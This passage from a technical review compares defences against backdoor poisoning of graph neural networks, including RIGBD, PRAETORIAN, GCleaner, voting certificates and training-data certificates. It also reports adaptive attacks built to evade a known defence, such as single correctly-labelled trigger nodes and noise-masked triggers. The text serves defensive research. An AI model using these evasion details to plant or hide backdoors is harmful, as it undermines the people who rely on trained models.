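| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 12.4% | 75.5% |
| DPGBA | Pubmed | 1.6% | 95.9% |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 61.5% |

The averages are 5% and 65%. All three groups used triggers of three nodes and the same split between training and test nodes, and all three poisoned 160 nodes on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv. But the PRAETORIAN tests used only 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed, while the other two groups used 40 and 160.

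Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD works against larger attacks but fails against more subtle ones. When they reduced the number of nodes poisoned by UGBA from 40 to 10, the attack success rate (ASR) under RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. But they also lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so the number of poisoned nodes may not be the cause. Nor can that number explain the gaps on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where it was equal. RIGBD also stopped a small attack in its own paper, where it found nine of the 10 nodes poisoned by DPGBA on Cora and cut the ASR from 87.8% to 0.05%.

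Their other explanation is that a dense trigger has several links to the poisoned node, so the trigger stays connected when RIGBD deletes some of them. This is a weakness, but it doesn't fit the pattern of failures. On Cora, DPGBA learned to attach each trigger by a single link, and the ASR was still 75.5% after RIGBD. Three links should not defeat the defence completely either, because with 20 rounds and $\beta=0.5$, the chance that at least one round removes all three is 93%.

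RIGBD could also choose the wrong target class. If a clean node has the highest score, the defence picks that node's class, trains the model against correct labels and leaves the poison in place. The ASR would then be high and the accuracy low, as they were on Pubmed in the PRAETORIAN tests. Accuracy with RIGBD there was 78.1% to 79.7% against these three attacks, 2.4 to 4.7 points lower than with no defence. In the CoGBD tests, it was about 84% to 85%. Averages such as 57.7% over five runs could also come from a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. Knowing which class RIGBD chose in each run would show whether this happened, but Yang, Tang and colleagues do not report it.

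The attacks also differed. GTA lowered accuracy on Cora to 75.9% in the PRAETORIAN tests but only to about 83% in the other two, so it can't have produced the same triggers. Yang, Tang and colleagues tuned their attacks for strength and tuned each defence on validation data. Pan and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and still found that RIGBD mostly worked, so RIGBD's original results are unlikely to be a fluke. But its success appears to depend on details of the attack that a defender can't know in advance. The most useful check would be to run RIGBD on the exact poisoned graphs from the PRAETORIAN tests, with both groups' code.

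### Why isn't deleting the poisoned nodes enough?

PRAETORIAN finds nearly all of the poison, but when Yang, Tang and colleagues deleted the nodes it had found and retrained the model normally, the average attack success rate was still 66.1%.

Some of the attack's remaining success could come from poisoned nodes that the defence missed. In a test on OGB-arxiv, Zhang, Lin and colleagues deliberately ran RIGBD with weak settings that found only 17% of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA. Deleting those nodes and retraining left an ASR of about 80%. When they instead kept those nodes and trained the model not to assign them to the target class, the ASR fell to 1.9%. The missed triggers resemble the ones the defence found, so training the model to resist the found triggers also helps it resist the others.

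Missed nodes can't be the whole explanation, because PRAETORIAN found every node that DPGBA poisoned on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr. A second cause is that some triggers mislead even models that have no backdoor. Few attack papers test for this, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues did. They removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained a GCN, and then attached triggers to the test nodes. The ASR was 34.7% on Cora (random guessing would give 14.3%) and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv (random guessing would give 2.5%). About a third of DPGBA's usual success on Cora therefore didn't need a backdoor.

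It is unclear whether these two causes together account for the 66.1%. The stronger triggers in the PRAETORIAN tests may cause clean models to misclassify more often, but those tests don't include an attack success rate for a model trained on clean data.

Detected triggers are worth keeping and using in training. RIGBD, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN all do this in some form. PRAETORIAN trains against both the poisoned nodes and the trigger nodes, which worked better than using the poisoned nodes alone. This training aims to make the model resistant to the trigger, which helps whether the model responds to the trigger because of poisoning or would have done so anyway.

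### Attacks that target the defence

Defences often do well against older attacks and then fail against attackers who know how they work, as the filters did. Yang, Tang and colleagues therefore designed attacks to evade PRAETORIAN. The most natural choice is a single trigger node with correct labels, which leaves no other trigger nodes to correlate with and only a weak influence to detect. Other versions trained DPGBA against part or all of the defence, used weak triggers in training and strong ones at activation, or used several target classes. These are the results on Cora:

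| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Clean accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger node, correct labels (DPGBA) | 53.7% | 18.1% | 83.1% |
| One trigger node, correct labels (UGBA) | 92.2% | 6.8% | 82.9% |
| DPGBA with partial knowledge of the defence | 72.3% | 3.0% | 83.2% |
| DPGBA with full knowledge of the defence | 98.1% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| Weak triggers in training (SBA, average of five versions) | 85.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
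| Several target classes (UGBA) | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.9% |

The first attack did best, although PRAETORIAN still cut its attack success rate (ASR) by about two thirds. The defence found only 26% of the trigger nodes when the attacker poisoned ten nodes, but with 40 poisoned nodes it found 60% of the triggers and the ASR fell to 0.4%.

The attacker with full knowledge of the defence failed to control the predictions but still lowered clean accuracy to 68.1%, compared with about 84% for a clean model. A model trained on clean data scored 66.2% on a graph with these triggers, so the triggers disrupt predictions even when no backdoor exists.

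Another attack hid the correlations by adding large random noise to the trigger nodes' features. To reach an ASR of 80% on Cora despite the defence, the attacker had to poison at least 80 nodes or use very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least 10 points. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that attackers must therefore accept either a low ASR or a conspicuous loss of accuracy. On Pubmed, however, an attacker could reach an ASR of 80% with a loss of as little as 2 points, though this required about 640 poisoned nodes or triggers of 50 nodes. A loss that small might not attract attention, so a defender would probably have to notice the added nodes instead.

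Unlike these attacks, SPEAR uses no trigger nodes. PRAETORIAN's first score measures a node's effect on its neighbours, but SPEAR's trigger mainly affects the node that carries it. Until someone tests PRAETORIAN against SPEAR, the low ASRs apply only to triggers made of added nodes.

### Repairing a finished model

A buyer who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can try to remove it without the poisoned data. *No Matter What You Do* (2024) describes GCleaner, which first reconstructs a likely trigger from the model's behaviour. It uses an explanation method to find where in a graph a trigger would have the most effect, then searches for a trigger that produces the backdoor's response. It then trains the model to stop responding to the recovered trigger. To protect ordinary accuracy, it uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs on clean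 data.

The paper reports that this reduces the ASR to about 10% with only 1% of the clean data. Retraining from scratch requires much more, so the method suits someone who has only a downloaded model and a few trusted examples. However, it searches for one trigger that works on many graphs. Attacks such as GTA make a different trigger for each graph, so a single recovered trigger may not represent them all.

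### Voting over random subsamples

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and classify many random subsamples of each input. If most subsamples contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor, the correct class should win a majority vote.

In node classification, this worked only moderately well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a version that randomly deletes links before each vote. These are the results for DPGBA on Cora:

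| Share of links deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 66.3% |

The last ASR is higher than expected from majority voting, since DPGBA's single trigger link would survive in only a fifth of the subsamples when the defender deletes 80% of links. The defence also lowers accuracy far more than RIGBD does, because deleting links at random removes useful information along with the trigger.

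The advantage of voting is that it can provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no trigger up to a certain size can change the result. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the random trigger for the Twitter experiment, also adapted this kind of defence to graph classification.

Take a graph of 63 accounts, about the average size in that experiment. It has

$$\frac{63\times62}{2}=1953$$

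pairs of accounts. Each subsample keeps the information about a random 10% of the pairs, or 195, and treats the rest as unlinked. Suppose that a trigger changes $m$ pairs. A subsample that includes none of them is exactly the same with and without the trigger, provided the model calculates each account's number of links from the subsample. The share of such subsamples is

$$\binom{1953-m}{195}\bigg/\binom{1953}{195}\approx0.9^m.$$

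In the best case for the defender, every subsample of the clean graph votes for the correct class. With two classes, the correct class is then certain to keep its majority if more than half of the subsamples contain no changed pair. A trigger of $t$ nodes can change up to $t(t-1)/2$ pairs:

| Trigger nodes | Pairs that can change | Unaffected subsamples | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 73% | Yes |
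| 4 | 6 | 53% | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 35% | No |
| 13 | 78 | 0.02% | No |

The certificate covers a trigger of at most four nodes, while the attack used 13. If only 90% of the clean subsamples vote correctly, the certificate holds only when the trigger affects fewer than 40% of them, which lowers the limit to three nodes.

The trigger usually changes fewer pairs than this worst case. In the Twitter attack, it changes about 38 on average, which would still leave only about 2% of the subsamples unaffected.

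A smaller sampling ratio would give a stronger guarantee, but each subsample would contain less of the graph. To cover all 78 pairs, the defender could keep at most about 0.9% of the pairs, or 17, in each subsample. In a typical Twitter graph, around nine of those 17 pairs would be links, and a model is unlikely to recognise a fake account from so little information.

An attack may still fail without a guarantee, since the certificate is based on the worst case, in which every affected subsample votes for the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues found that the defence worked in some of their experiments and failed in others.

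### Guarantees about the training data

The voting certificate covers changes to an input after training. Gosch and colleagues certify the training process as well. Their method checks whether any permitted change to the features of the attacker's nodes could lead training to produce a model that makes a different prediction for a given test node.

Training a new network for every possible change is impossible, so they use the support vector machine that is equivalent to a very wide GNN. They first calculate upper and lower limits for each similarity $Q_{ij}$ between nodes under the permitted changes. They then replace the training problem with the conditions that the importance $\alpha_i$ of each training node must satisfy in a fully trained machine:

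$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_i=0&\;\Rightarrow\;y_if(i)\ge1,\\
0<\alpha_i<C&\;\Rightarrow\;y_if(i)=1,\\
\alpha_i=C&\;\Rightarrow\;y_if(i)\le1.
\end{aligned}$$

When the machine classifies training node $i$ correctly by a wide margin, the product $y_if(i)$ is large and the node has no influence on the result. A node that the machine misclassifies, or classifies correctly by only a small margin, has the maximum influence $C$.

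These conditions turn the two-level poisoning problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record which case applies to each node. A solver looks for the lowest score the attacker could give to a test node whose clean score is positive. If the clean score is 0.8 and the lowest possible score is 0.1, the prediction can't change, and the node has a certificate. If the lowest score is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the limits on the similarities may allow combinations that no real graph could produce.

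The calculation can be very slow, so the method is practical only for small datasets. With 40 labelled nodes and three cases for each, there are about $10^{19}$ combinations, although a solver can rule out many without checking them.

The guarantee also doesn't cover most of the attacks in the experiments above. It covers limited changes to node features, including test-time changes that activate a backdoor, but assumes that links and labels stay the same. UGBA and DPGBA add nodes, and even SPEAR, which changes only features, relies on false labels.
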